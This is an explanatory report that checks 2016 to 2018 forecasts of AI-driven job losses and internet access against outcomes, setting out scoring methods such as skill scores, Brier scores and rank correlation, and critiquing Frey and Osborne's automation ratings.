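# How the 2016 to 2018 forecasts about AI, jobs and internet access turned out

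## The forecasts of 2016 to 2018 and why they can now be checked

Between 2016 and 2018, consultancies, international organisations, campaign groups and academics published many numerical forecasts of how many jobs robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy or create, how much AI would add to the economy, how many people would be online, and how poor countries would fare. Newspapers repeated the forecasts, often without their dates and conditions. Many of those dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

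Fear of machines taking work is much older than AI. John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. The fear revived in the early 2010s because of progress in machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with. In October 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) of the University of Oxford used the 2004 example and Google's announcement to argue that computers were no longer confined to routine work. They rated 702 US occupations and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation.

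Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, counted more than 5,000 citations of the Oxford study by January 2020 and found that researchers had applied its ratings to Germany, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. McKinsey and the World Bank both cited the study. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also used the ratings, but its researchers looked at the separate tasks within each job and put only 9% of jobs at high risk.

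The numbers on internet access grew instead out of a United Nations target. In September 2015 the UN's 193 member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, which included a target of universal and affordable internet access by 2020 in the least developed countries (LDCs), a group of several dozen poor countries that the UN designates. Campaigners could now measure progress against that target, and within months the Alliance for Affordable Internet calculated in *The 2015-16 Affordability Report* that, on current trends, the LDCs would reach it in 2042.

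Firms that sell advice to companies supplied many of the job numbers. In *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017), Gartner expected AI to eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 and create 2.3 million. Forrester's *Automation Will Displace 24.7 Million Jobs And Add 14.9 Million Jobs* gave those totals for the United States by 2027. The World Economic Forum (WEF), the Geneva body that hosts the yearly Davos meeting, surveyed large employers for *The Future of Jobs* (2016). Most of these organisations had aims besides forecasting. Gartner pointed its clients to a fuller report, the WEF described its study as a call to action, and the Alliance wanted governments to change their broadband policies.

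### The table of January 2018

By early 2018 there were so many job forecasts that journalists began cataloguing them. *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) put eighteen entries in one table, which is reproduced below with the figures rounded to millions of jobs. An asterisk marks a number that the magazine calculated itself.

| Due | Where | Jobs (millions) | Forecaster |
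|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | World | 0.9 to 1.5 | Metra Martech |
| 2018 | US | 13.9* lost, 3.1* created | Forrester |
| 2020 | World | 1 to 2 | Metra Martech |
| 2020 | World | 1.8 lost, 2.3 created | Gartner |
| 2020 | 15 economies | 7.1 lost, 2 created | World Economic Forum |
| 2021 | World | 1.9 to 3.5 | International Federation of Robotics |
| 2021 | US | 9.1* | Forrester |
| 2022 | World | 1,000 | Thomas Frey |
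| 2025 | US | 24.2* lost, 13.6* created | Forrester |
| 2025 | US | 3.4 | ScienceAlert |
| 2027 | US | 24.7 lost, 14.9 created | Forrester |
| 2030 | World | 2,000 | Thomas Frey |
| 2030 | World | 400 to 800 lost, 555 to 890 created | McKinsey |
| 2030 | US | 58.2* | PwC |
| 2035 | US | 80 | Bank of England |
| 2035 | UK | 15 | Bank of England |
| No date | US | 13.6* | OECD |
| No date | UK | 13.7 | IPPR, a British think tank |

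Where a row has a single number, it is not always a count of jobs lost. Metra Martech and the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, were most likely counting jobs that robots create. Thomas Frey, a futurist and not the Oxford researcher of the same surname, forecast far larger losses than the rest. He predicted that a billion jobs would be gone by 2022, about a third of the jobs held by the world's roughly three billion workers.

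Even the sober entries differ widely. For 2020, Gartner expected 1.8 million job losses worldwide, while the WEF expected 7.1 million in only 15 economies. Gartner's figure covers jobs lost to AI, while the WEF asked personnel chiefs and other executives at 371 companies about everything affecting their workforces, including ageing populations, climate change and political instability, and scaled up the answers. Those executives thought AI would not have advanced far enough by 2020 to have a widespread effect on employment, so the WEF row does not really belong under the magazine's heading, "Predicted Jobs Automation Will Create and Destroy". With job gains included, Gartner expected half a million more jobs and the WEF about five million fewer.

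For the rows marked with an asterisk, the magazine converted a percentage from a report into a number of jobs. PwC had put 38% of US jobs at high risk by the early 2030s, and the magazine's unrounded figure of 58,164,320 is exactly 38% of 153,064,000. The figure therefore looks much more precise than the estimate behind it. Later in 2018 Futurism, a technology news site, drew on the table and attributed one of these converted numbers to Forrester, reporting that by Forrester's own calculations the United States would lose nearly 14 million jobs to automation that year.

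The eighteen rows are also less independent than they look. Frey and Osborne asked the magazine to remove their study from the table because it gave no specific count of lost jobs and no timescale, and the magazine did so. But other rows still relied on their ratings. Wolters lists the Bank of England's estimate for Britain among those that applied the ratings to another country, and the OECD's researchers used them too. PwC built on the OECD's approach, according to Quartz, a business news site that compared five of these studies in 2017. Several rows would therefore share any error in the original ratings, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

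In January 2018, MIT Technology Review concluded from all this that "we have no idea how many jobs will actually be lost", which was fair at the time.

### Four kinds of number

Part of the confusion came from grouping different kinds of statements together. Scoring a number requires knowing what its makers were claiming.

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a stated date, with or without a probability. Gartner's 1.8 million is an example, since it has a quantity, a place and a year. The online textbook *Forecasting, planning and goals* (OTexts) defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible and separates it from goals, which are what one would like to happen.

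Goals like these become targets when a body attaches a level and a date to them, but setting a target does not mean that anyone expects to reach it. A press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, *UN Broadband Commission sets global broadband targets* (2018), contains both a forecast and targets. It opens with a forecast that half the world's people would be online by the end of 2019, then gives the targets of the Broadband Commission, a group of executives, officials and academics. By 2025 the share of people using the internet "should reach" 75% worldwide, 65% in developing countries and 35% in the LDCs. If the LDCs fall short of 35%, the Commission will have missed a target rather than made a wrong forecast. One day later the United Nations, in *World's Least Developed Countries on Target to Achieve Universal and Affordable Internet* (2018), announced that the same countries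 were on track for universal access by 2020. The two announcements are consistent only if "access" means that a network is within reach and affordable, whether or not people use it.

A scenario is a result that follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. Climate scientists have long practice with the idea, and the IPCC, in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), described scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". The IPCC is the UN's panel on climate science. McKinsey's range for 2030 is a scenario in this sense. As Wolters explains, McKinsey's analysts made a chain of assumptions:

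1. when machines would reach each human capability that a task needs;
2. how long firms would take to turn the capability into a product;
3. when the product would cost less than the worker's wage;
4. how fast employers would adopt it, with half of them doing so after anywhere from 5 to 16 years.

McKinsey's estimate ranges from 10 million to 800 million jobs, with a midpoint of 400 million, depending on the assumed pace of automation. The magazine's table gives only the upper half of this range, "400 to 800 million". Few readers of the headline that robots might "steal" 800 million jobs would have known that the same study's low estimate was 10 million.

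The Alliance for Affordable Internet's figures are harder to classify. It wrote that it "predicts" universal access in the LDCs only in 2042, and that 16% of people in the poorest countries and 53% of people worldwide would be online in 2020, all on the condition that governments did not speed up reform. But its staff were campaigning for faster reform, which would make the numbers too low. A scorer can still treat the figures as forecasts, since they have dates and make the usual assumption that trends continue. If more people came online than the Alliance projected, though, readers cannot tell from the total alone whether the forecast was wrong or the campaign worked.

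An exposure estimate gives the share of jobs or tasks that technology could in principle do, not the share that employers will automate. The best-known is Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% of US jobs. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect what employers do. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Readers still treated the figure as a forecast. *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017), a critical piece from ITIF, a Washington think tank, described the study as a warning that technology "will destroy" 47% of US jobs. Quartz likewise wrote, in a heading about the OECD paper, that 9% of jobs "will be replaced by automation".

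The Oxford paper makes a vague forecast in its introduction, that truck driving and legal writing "will soon be automated", and gives its caveats only some forty pages later.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and the results. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because a single event that fails to happen is compatible with a 70% chance. It also takes stated probabilities, and the headline job forecasts in the magazine's table had none. The share of experts who hold a view can't replace them, because it doesn't measure how sure each expert was. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published an article citing a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly half of 1,896 experts thought technology would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. Frey and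 Osborne did give each occupation a probability, but it was the probability that machines could do the whole job at some point. They noted that this can be judged only once it has happened.

### What has come due

The forecasts cover three subjects: jobs and growth, internet access, and the effect of AI on poor countries. The table below sorts examples from the first two by horizon, the date by which each is supposed to come true.

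| Horizon | Jobs and growth | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| By 2020 to 2022 | Gartner: 1.8 million jobs lost and 2.3 million created in 2020; $2.9 trillion of business value from AI in 2021. World Economic Forum: 7.1 million lost and 2 million gained, 2015 to 2020 | ITU: half the world online by the end of 2019. Alliance for Affordable Internet: 53% of the world and 16% of people in the poorest countries online in 2020 |
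| By 2025 | Gartner: two million net new jobs | ITU: Broadband Commission targets of 75% worldwide, 65% in developing countries, 35% in LDCs |
| 2030 or later | McKinsey: 400 to 800 million jobs lost by 2030. PwC: 38% of US jobs at high risk by the early 2030s | Alliance for Affordable Internet: universal access in LDCs in 2042 |

As of December 2026, the forecasts in the first two rows can be scored. The forecasts for 2020 are complicated by the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody making them in 2016 or 2017 had in mind, and which put people out of work and pushed others online that year. For the last row, we can only check whether events are on course. Forrester's forecast that 24.7 million US jobs would be displaced by 2027 falls between the groups, and its date is a year away.

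Poor countries have no column because the job forecasters wrote so little about them. None of the eighteen entries in the magazine's table singles one out. As the World Economic Forum acknowledged, this was partly because a large share of the world's workers are in agriculture, and "technology optimists and alarmists" alike had little to say about it. Much of the work that did exist on poor countries relied on the Oxford ratings, and estimates based on those ratings have no time horizon unless the forecasters add one.

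## How to turn an old forecast into a test

Scoring old forecasts involves choosing which ones to include, how to read them and which statistics to compare them with. A scorer who makes these choices after looking up the outcome can reach almost any verdict. The scorer should therefore settle as many of the six steps below as possible before checking what happened.

### Step 1: Choose the forecasts by a rule

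The US grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to argue for it by listing old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list famous failures. It is tempting to pick the failures from the job forecasts of 2016 to 2018, because Thomas Frey's forecast of a billion lost jobs makes a better story than one that was a little too high.

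Choosing forecasts by a fixed rule keeps a scorer from picking them by how they turned out. For example, the scorer could take every row of MIT Technology Review's 2018 table that has a date of 2025 or earlier, which selects ten of the eighteen rows. The magazine calculated three of those ten from Forrester's percentages, so the scorer must decide whether to count figures that the forecaster never published. Including all three would also count one firm three times.

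It helps to publish the rule beforehand, because readers can then see any departure from it. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts, and the researchers publicly registered their plan in advance. They then used a slightly different set of source documents.

### Step 2: Restate each forecast in five parts

A forecast needs five parts before it can be scored: who made it, what quantity it concerns, where, by when, and how sure the forecaster was. Old forecasts often lack at least one. Among Open Philanthropy's examples, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 lacks only a confidence level. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has dates but no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

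The table below turns Gartner's forecast and the Oxford study's 47% figure into tests. The study dates from 2013, but this report includes it because Frey and Osborne published the journal version in September 2016.

| | Gartner | Frey and Osborne |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A firm that advises companies | Two University of Oxford researchers |
| What quantity | 1.8 million jobs eliminated by AI, 2.3 million created | The share of jobs in occupations rated 70% or more likely to be fully automatable |
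| Where | Worldwide | United States, with the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 |
| By when | 2020 | "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" |
| How sure | Not stated | A probability for each occupation, but of being automatable, not of losing jobs |

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne declined to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take and said they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition of the labour market". They also avoided predicting how many years engineers would need to overcome the remaining obstacles, and they looked only at machines replacing workers, not at any new jobs that might follow. After getting their study removed from the magazine's table, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They said it estimated how exposed existing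 jobs were and did not address the pace of automation.

The 2013 paper is less consistent than that. In it, Osborne and Frey wrote that their probability scale "can be seen as a rough timeline", on which the occupations with high ratings "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Their conclusion describes the 47% as "jobs we expect could be automated relatively soon". The experts at the Oxford workshop had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm rated them as automatable. Even in the 2018 article, Osborne and Frey wrote that the algorithm "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. If they count that opening as evidence for a rating, other events can be evidence against one.

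Frey and Osborne's 47% figure has at least three readings. In the headlines, it meant that nearly half of US jobs would disappear within ten or twenty years. Nobody can score Frey and Osborne on that claim, because they gave no total of lost jobs and no firm date. A scorer can still test it, but should attribute it to the newspapers, which changed "could" to "will".

On a more careful reading, the forecast is that machines could do the work in 47% of US jobs, whether or not employers use them. If machines take over an occupation, employment data could confirm its rating as automatable, but the data could never refute such a rating. An occupation that still employs many people in 2033 might be one that machines can't do, or one where workers are cheaper than machines.

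A scorer can test the ratings as a forecast of order, in which occupations with high ratings should lose ground to occupations with low ones. In *Behind the headline number*, the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) accepted that the ratings were never meant to match actual changes in employment. They asked only whether the ratings helped to explain which US occupations grew faster than others between 2013 and 2018. The ratings did not help once the economists took account of how routine each occupation's work was. Frey and Osborne could object that they had declined to forecast the mix of occupations, but a "rough timeline" implies an order, and without one the individual ratings would have little practical use. A stronger objection, though one that weakens each year, is that five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two.

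### Step 3: Pick the outcome series and its vintage

The outcome series is the set of published figures that the scorer will treat as what happened. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so the scorer must also name the data vintage, meaning which published version counts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, gives an example question, posed on 1 July 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The answer comes from the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August, and later revisions do not affect the score.

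Few old forecasts are this specific, so the scorer has to choose a vintage of the data. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2016 that 40% of people in some country were online and that 50% would be by 2020. The statistical agency later lowers its 2016 figure to 36% and publishes 47% for 2020. The forecast level was three points too high, but the forecast rise of ten points was one point too low. When the starting figure has changed, scoring the rise is fairer, with the start and end taken from the same vintage. The forecasts of internet access have this problem because the UN's internet statistics have been revised.

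Even a final figure may be an estimate from a survey. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has scored its own job forecasts for decades, gave the example of an occupation that it expected to grow from 8,000 jobs to 11,000 (BLS, 1999). If the survey shows 10,000, the forecast seems to be 10% too high. But if the survey's standard error is 10%, true employment could be anywhere from 9,000 to 11,000, and the forecast might have been exactly right. A scorer who treats the survey figure as the truth can mistake survey error for a difference in accuracy between forecasters.

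Sometimes no data series matches the forecast. Open Philanthropy's researchers tried to check a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. They found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Gartner's forecast is harder to check because its 1.8 million refers to jobs that AI eliminated, and ordinary employment statistics count the people in work without recording why a job disappeared.

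### Step 4: Pick a baseline

A forecast can be close to the outcome just because the question was easy. Open Philanthropy's example is a forecast that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. The baseline shows how well someone could have done with no special knowledge.

Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, used two baselines. One assumes that the latest figure will not change. The other assumes that the coming change will equal the change over the previous period of the same length, so for a forecast from 1988 to 2000 they used the change from 1976 to 1988. Both use only data available when the forecast was made. A baseline built from later data would be unfair to the forecaster.

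In 1989 the BLS forecast a US labour force of 141.1 million in 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. To make a baseline, Stekler and Thomas combined the population forecast available in 1989 with the 1988 rates at which people of each age and sex worked or looked for work. This gave 134.8 million, which was 6.1 million too low, while the BLS forecast was 0.2 million too high.

The BLS now routinely compares its forecasts with what it calls naive models. For occupations, according to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the naive model assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. That assumption is a weak baseline for a ranking of occupations like Frey and Osborne's, because it doesn't rank them. Coelli and Borland used a stronger baseline, the division of jobs into routine and non-routine that economists had used since 2003, ten years before Frey and Osborne's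 study. For questions with a fixed list of answers, the baseline can be chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote such questions for his study of expert political judgement so that he could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp".

### Step 5: Pick a score

The numbers in these examples are invented unless a source is named. In 2016, a consultancy predicted that 60% of adults in an imaginary country would be online in 2020. The share was 37% in 2012, 50% in 2016 and 64% in 2020.

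**Percentage error** = 100 × |forecast − outcome| ÷ outcome

The vertical bars mean the sign is dropped. Here the percentage error is 100 × 4 ÷ 64, or about 6%. BLS (1997) gave this measure the most attention in its evaluations because an error of 1,000 jobs is trivial in an occupation of a million people but serious in one of 8,000. When there are many forecasts, the scorer averages the percentage errors, often giving more weight to larger occupations.

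The formula breaks down when the outcome is close to zero and is undefined when the outcome is zero, as Weisstein notes in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error*. This matters for net job change, which is often small. If a forecaster expects half a million net new jobs and the economy adds 10,000, the error is 4,900%. Applying the formula to total employment makes large errors look small, because five million jobs is less than 0.2% of the world's three billion. In the BLS's 1999 example, the forecast of 11,000 jobs was 10% too high, but the forecast gain of 3,000 was 50% more than the actual gain of 2,000. It's therefore worth reporting the error in both total employment and net job change.

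**Skill score** = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. In the imaginary country, the "no change" baseline is 50%, which is wrong by 14 points, so the consultancy's skill score is 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. The "past trend" baseline assumes another 13-point rise, to 63%, which is wrong by one point, so the skill score is 1 − 4/1, or −3. The same forecast does well against one baseline and badly against the other, so the scorer should choose the baseline before seeing the outcome. In the real BLS example, the skill score is 1 − 0.2/6.1, or 0.97.

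**Rank correlation** = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's forecast rank and its actual rank. This is Spearman's version, which works when no two items tie. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the example below, forecast rank 1 is the occupation judged most at risk, and actual rank 1 is the one whose employment did worst.

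| Occupation | Rank by forecast risk | Rank by actual job change | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clerks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drivers | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooks | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Nurses | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every occupation in the table had grown, because the score ignores the size of the changes. It therefore suits the Oxford ratings, which imply an order but no amounts, but it can't be used to check a forecast total.

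**Coverage** = number of outcomes inside the stated ranges ÷ number of ranges

Suppose a forecaster gives ten ranges and claims to be 80% sure of each. If only five of the outcomes fall inside, coverage is 50% and the ranges were too narrow. A forecaster can get perfect coverage by making every range enormous, so scorers should report the width as well. McKinsey's range of 10 million to 800 million jobs is so wide that the outcome would probably fall inside it, and McKinsey gave no confidence level to test.

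**Brier score** = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 70% and 20% to two events that don't. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25.

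The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't have this property, because 51% and 99% count the same.

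Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores are twice as large as those from the formula above. Anyone comparing scores from different publications should check which version each one uses. On his scale, his ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 20%, taken as the usual chance of rain, would have scored 0.44. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting calibration next to the Brier score, because every measure has flaws.

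### Why one forecast cannot show calibration

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. For an overconfident forecaster, the share might be only 40%. One of these events happening is only mild evidence that the forecaster is well calibrated, since they happen fairly often for the overconfident one too. After twenty of these forecasts the two are easier to tell apart, because about 14 of the events should have happened for the well-calibrated forecaster and about 8 for the overconfident one.

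To measure calibration, a scorer groups many forecasts by their stated probability and compares the probabilities in each group with how often the events happened. Brier did this with 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but no more than half the time even in the 80% to 100% group, so the forecaster was overconfident.

The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. Ten job forecasts for 2020 are not ten separate tests, because the pandemic affected them all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Many forecasts from 2016 to 2018 came without probabilities, so a scorer can report their errors and skill but not their calibration.

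### Step 6: Record what cannot be scored, and why

Suppose a scorer collects ten forecasts, finds six too vague to judge, and reports that three of the other four came true. The 75% success rate is correct for those four, but it omits the finding that most of the forecasts couldn't be judged. Leaving out the six also favors vague forecasters, because someone who never commits to a date or a quantity never has a recorded failure. Scorers can prevent this by listing each unscored forecast and the reason it wasn't scored.

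| Statement | Reason for not scoring it as a forecast |
|---|---|
| Oxford study: 47% of US jobs at high risk | Exposure estimate without a firm date; score the ranking instead |
| IPPR: 13.7 million UK jobs | No date |
| PwC: 38% of US jobs at high risk by the early 2030s | Exposure estimate, and its horizon has not passed |
| Broadband Commission: 35% of people in LDCs online by 2025 | Target; report the distance from it |
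| BLS: US employment projections for 2010 to 2020 | The BLS declined to evaluate them because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data |

The scorer should not guess at what a forecast leaves out. Some researchers have proposed inferring a probability from words like "likely", but Open Philanthropy wanted much more validation of the method before relying on it, since people use such words for very different degrees of confidence.

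### What goes wrong, and how it shows

The most common mistake in checking job forecasts is to compare gross losses with net employment, for example by citing the unemployment rate or total employment to refute a forecast of jobs lost. Gartner expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, so a rise in total employment would fit its forecast even if all the predicted losses had occurred. A scorer should compare net forecasts with net outcomes, though even that comparison is rough because total employment also reflects population growth, interest rates and other factors that affect hiring.

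**The pandemic** is a problem for any forecast with a window that includes 2020. Unrelated forecasters all missing in the same direction in the same year is a sign of a shared shock. Leaving out the affected years, as the BLS did for 2010 to 2020, would remove many of the forecasts from 2016 to 2018. Alternatives are to check progress at the end of 2019 as well as at the forecast's own date, or to compare the forecast with a baseline, since the pandemic upset the baseline too. It also helps to look at shares of employment instead of totals. According to the BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, occupations grew by an average of 12.9% between 2014 and 2024, against a forecast of 6.5%. The BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries from the 2008 recession and the pandemic. But when it added up the errors in the shares of 22 broad groups of occupations, the forecast's total was 9.6 points,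 against 11.5 for the naive model. That is a skill score of 0.17, so the forecast had some value even though its growth rate was far too low. For detailed occupations, the skill score was only 0.07.

Changes to occupation codes can look like changes in jobs. The US government revised its list of occupations in 2010 and 2018, and when officials split or merge an occupation, its employment appears to jump or disappear. For this reason, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) scored its forecasts for 2012 to 2022, it kept only the occupations with a one-to-one match between the old and new codes. This may remove the occupations that technology is changing most. For 2014 to 2024, the BLS instead mapped all the old codes onto new ones, combining occupations or splitting their employment according to past ratios. A scorer should report how many occupations dropped out. Coelli and Borland, for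 example, could use 701 of the 702 Oxford occupations in their main comparison, but only 666 when they added an index of how routine the work was.

**A target scored as a forecast** can usually be recognized by its verb, such as the Broadband Commission's "should reach". The scorer should look for a separate statement of what the organization expected to happen, and score nothing if there isn't one.

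Forecasts that changed behaviour are the hardest to test. A warning may lead people to prevent what it warned about, which makes the forecast look wrong. Coelli and Borland wrote in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that the Oxford figure had led to calls for a universal basic income and for a "work guarantee" to share out the remaining jobs. But calls for a policy don't save jobs by themselves. Before accepting the defence that a warning prevented the outcome, a scorer should ask for evidence that someone acted because of the forecast, that the action came early enough to matter, and that outcomes differed where nobody acted. The Alliance for Affordable Internet has a better claim to this defence than most forecasters, because it stated in advance that its figures assumed governments would not speed up reform.

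### Whether to score conditional statements at all

Some forecasters object to such tests, arguing that they only predicted what would happen if certain assumptions held, and that those assumptions did not hold. Logically they are right, because a failed assumption does not make a conditional forecast false. McKinsey's job numbers, for example, depended on assumptions about how fast firms adopt machines, and the BLS assumes full employment in the final year of each forecast.

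A scorer can test the step from A to B. Stekler and Thomas did this with the BLS's labour force forecast for 2000. They replaced the Census Bureau population forecast that the BLS had used with the actual population of 2000 and recalculated. The forecast rose from 141.1 million to 144.7 million, which was 3.8 million too high. The Census Bureau had expected too few people, the BLS had expected too large a share of them to be in the labour force, and the two errors almost cancelled out. The BLS's near-perfect result was partly luck, which a scorer could discover only by testing the conditional part.

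Another way is to compare the forecast with an outcome that meets its condition. The BLS assumes full employment, so it compares its forecast of economic output with an estimate of what the economy could have produced at full capacity, not with actual output. This avoids blaming the forecaster for a recession, but the estimate of full capacity can be disputed.

Neither method works if the forecaster did not publish the model or the assumptions. The scorer can then check only whether the assumptions held, and should record how often they did, because a forecaster whose conditions never come true is of little help to decision makers. Coelli and Borland read the Oxford study as a forecast of job losses if technology were the only influence on employment. That condition never holds, which is a good reason not to score the 47% as a total. This objection is weaker against a test of the ranking,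 because other influences could completely hide the effect of technology only if they lined up with the ratings, occupation by occupation.

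## Scoring the estimates of which occupations were at risk

Economists have now compared Frey and Osborne's ratings with more than a decade of employment data. They have tested whether jobs in high-risk occupations disappeared on anything like the scale of the 47% headline figure, and whether those occupations did worse than the rest. The results differ, and judging them requires knowing how Frey and Osborne made the ratings.

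### How 70 labels became 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US government database of almost a thousand occupations. It lists each occupation's tasks and scores the occupation on skills, abilities and working conditions. Their method had four steps.

1. They picked 70 occupations whose label they were "highly confident about". At a workshop in Oxford in early 2013, they and a group of machine learning researchers read the O\*NET description of each one. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming that enough data was available. They answered yes for 37 occupations and no for 33.
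2. They chose nine O\*NET scores to stand for three kinds of work that machines found hard, which they called engineering bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
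3. They fitted a statistical model that linked the nine scores to the 70 labels, then used it to rate all 702 occupations from 0 to 1.
4. They counted every job in an occupation rated 0.7 or higher as being at high risk. With 2010 employment figures, that came to 47% of US jobs.

The simplest model for the third step is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum *s* of the nine scores into a probability:

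rating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Frey and Osborne got a much better fit from a Gaussian process, a method that lets *s* take almost any smooth shape, so that occupations with similar scores get similar ratings. Most of the ratings were close to 0 or 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne interpreted the gap to mean that automation would come in two waves with a "technological plateau" between them. Coelli and Borland think the gap much more likely resulted from this type of model and the nearly even split between yes and no labels.

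Everything after the first step depends on the 70 labels, and some of them are hard to defend. The workshop labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O\*NET task list includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and designing record-keeping systems. The workshop was also told to assume that data was available, which left out the work of gathering it, a large part of many jobs. Twelve of the thirteen professional and technical occupations it labelled automatable score average or above on "getting information".

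The labels also largely reproduce the older division between routine work, which follows steps a programmer could write down, and non-routine work. Coelli and Borland classed 20 of the 70 occupations as routine, and all of those except plumbers were labelled automatable, compared with only 18 of the 50 non-routine occupations. A model trained on these labels was therefore likely to repeat much of what the routine classification already showed.

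Coelli and Borland found that, across 698 occupations, the risk ratings rise with finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working conditions. The ratings should fall if dexterity, one of the three bottlenecks, protects jobs from machines. When they rebuilt the ratings with two simpler models, the protective effect was still mostly missing, so they suspect the labels rather than the statistics. Frey and Osborne had noticed the pattern in their own results but did not pursue it.

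### What the 0.7 cut-off does

Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US jobs at high risk for a range of cut-offs, using two sets of their own ratings as well as Frey and Osborne's. They left out self-employed people, which may be why they got 48.2% at the 0.7 cut-off instead of Frey and Osborne's 47%.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's ratings | Simple logistic model | Extended logistic model |
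|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Any cut-off is arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects the headline figure, which would have been 31% with a cut-off of 0.9 and 64% with 0.5. The figure also depends on the model. At a cut-off of 0.9, the three models, all trained on the same 70 labels, give figures from 31% to 51%.

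The share of automatable jobs can be estimated without a cut-off. If the ratings are real probabilities, the expected share is the average rating, weighted by employment. That average equals the area under a curve showing the share of jobs above each possible cut-off. Coelli and Borland do not calculate it, but their figures imply that it is at least 52%. At least 64.2% of jobs lie above any cut-off up to 0.5, which contributes at least 0.32 to the area, and the cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95 contribute at least another 0.20. The 47% figure is therefore the result of one unexplained choice among several reasonable ones, rather than a cautious or bold reading of the ratings.

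### Why the OECD's estimates are lower

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. They objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures while another spends it advising clients, and a machine might replace only the first.

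Their method still starts from the Oxford ratings. They took an OECD survey in which workers report their tasks and estimated how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's ratings. They then used that relation to give each worker a separate probability of automation. A worker in a high-risk occupation who often does tasks associated with low ratings gets a lower probability.

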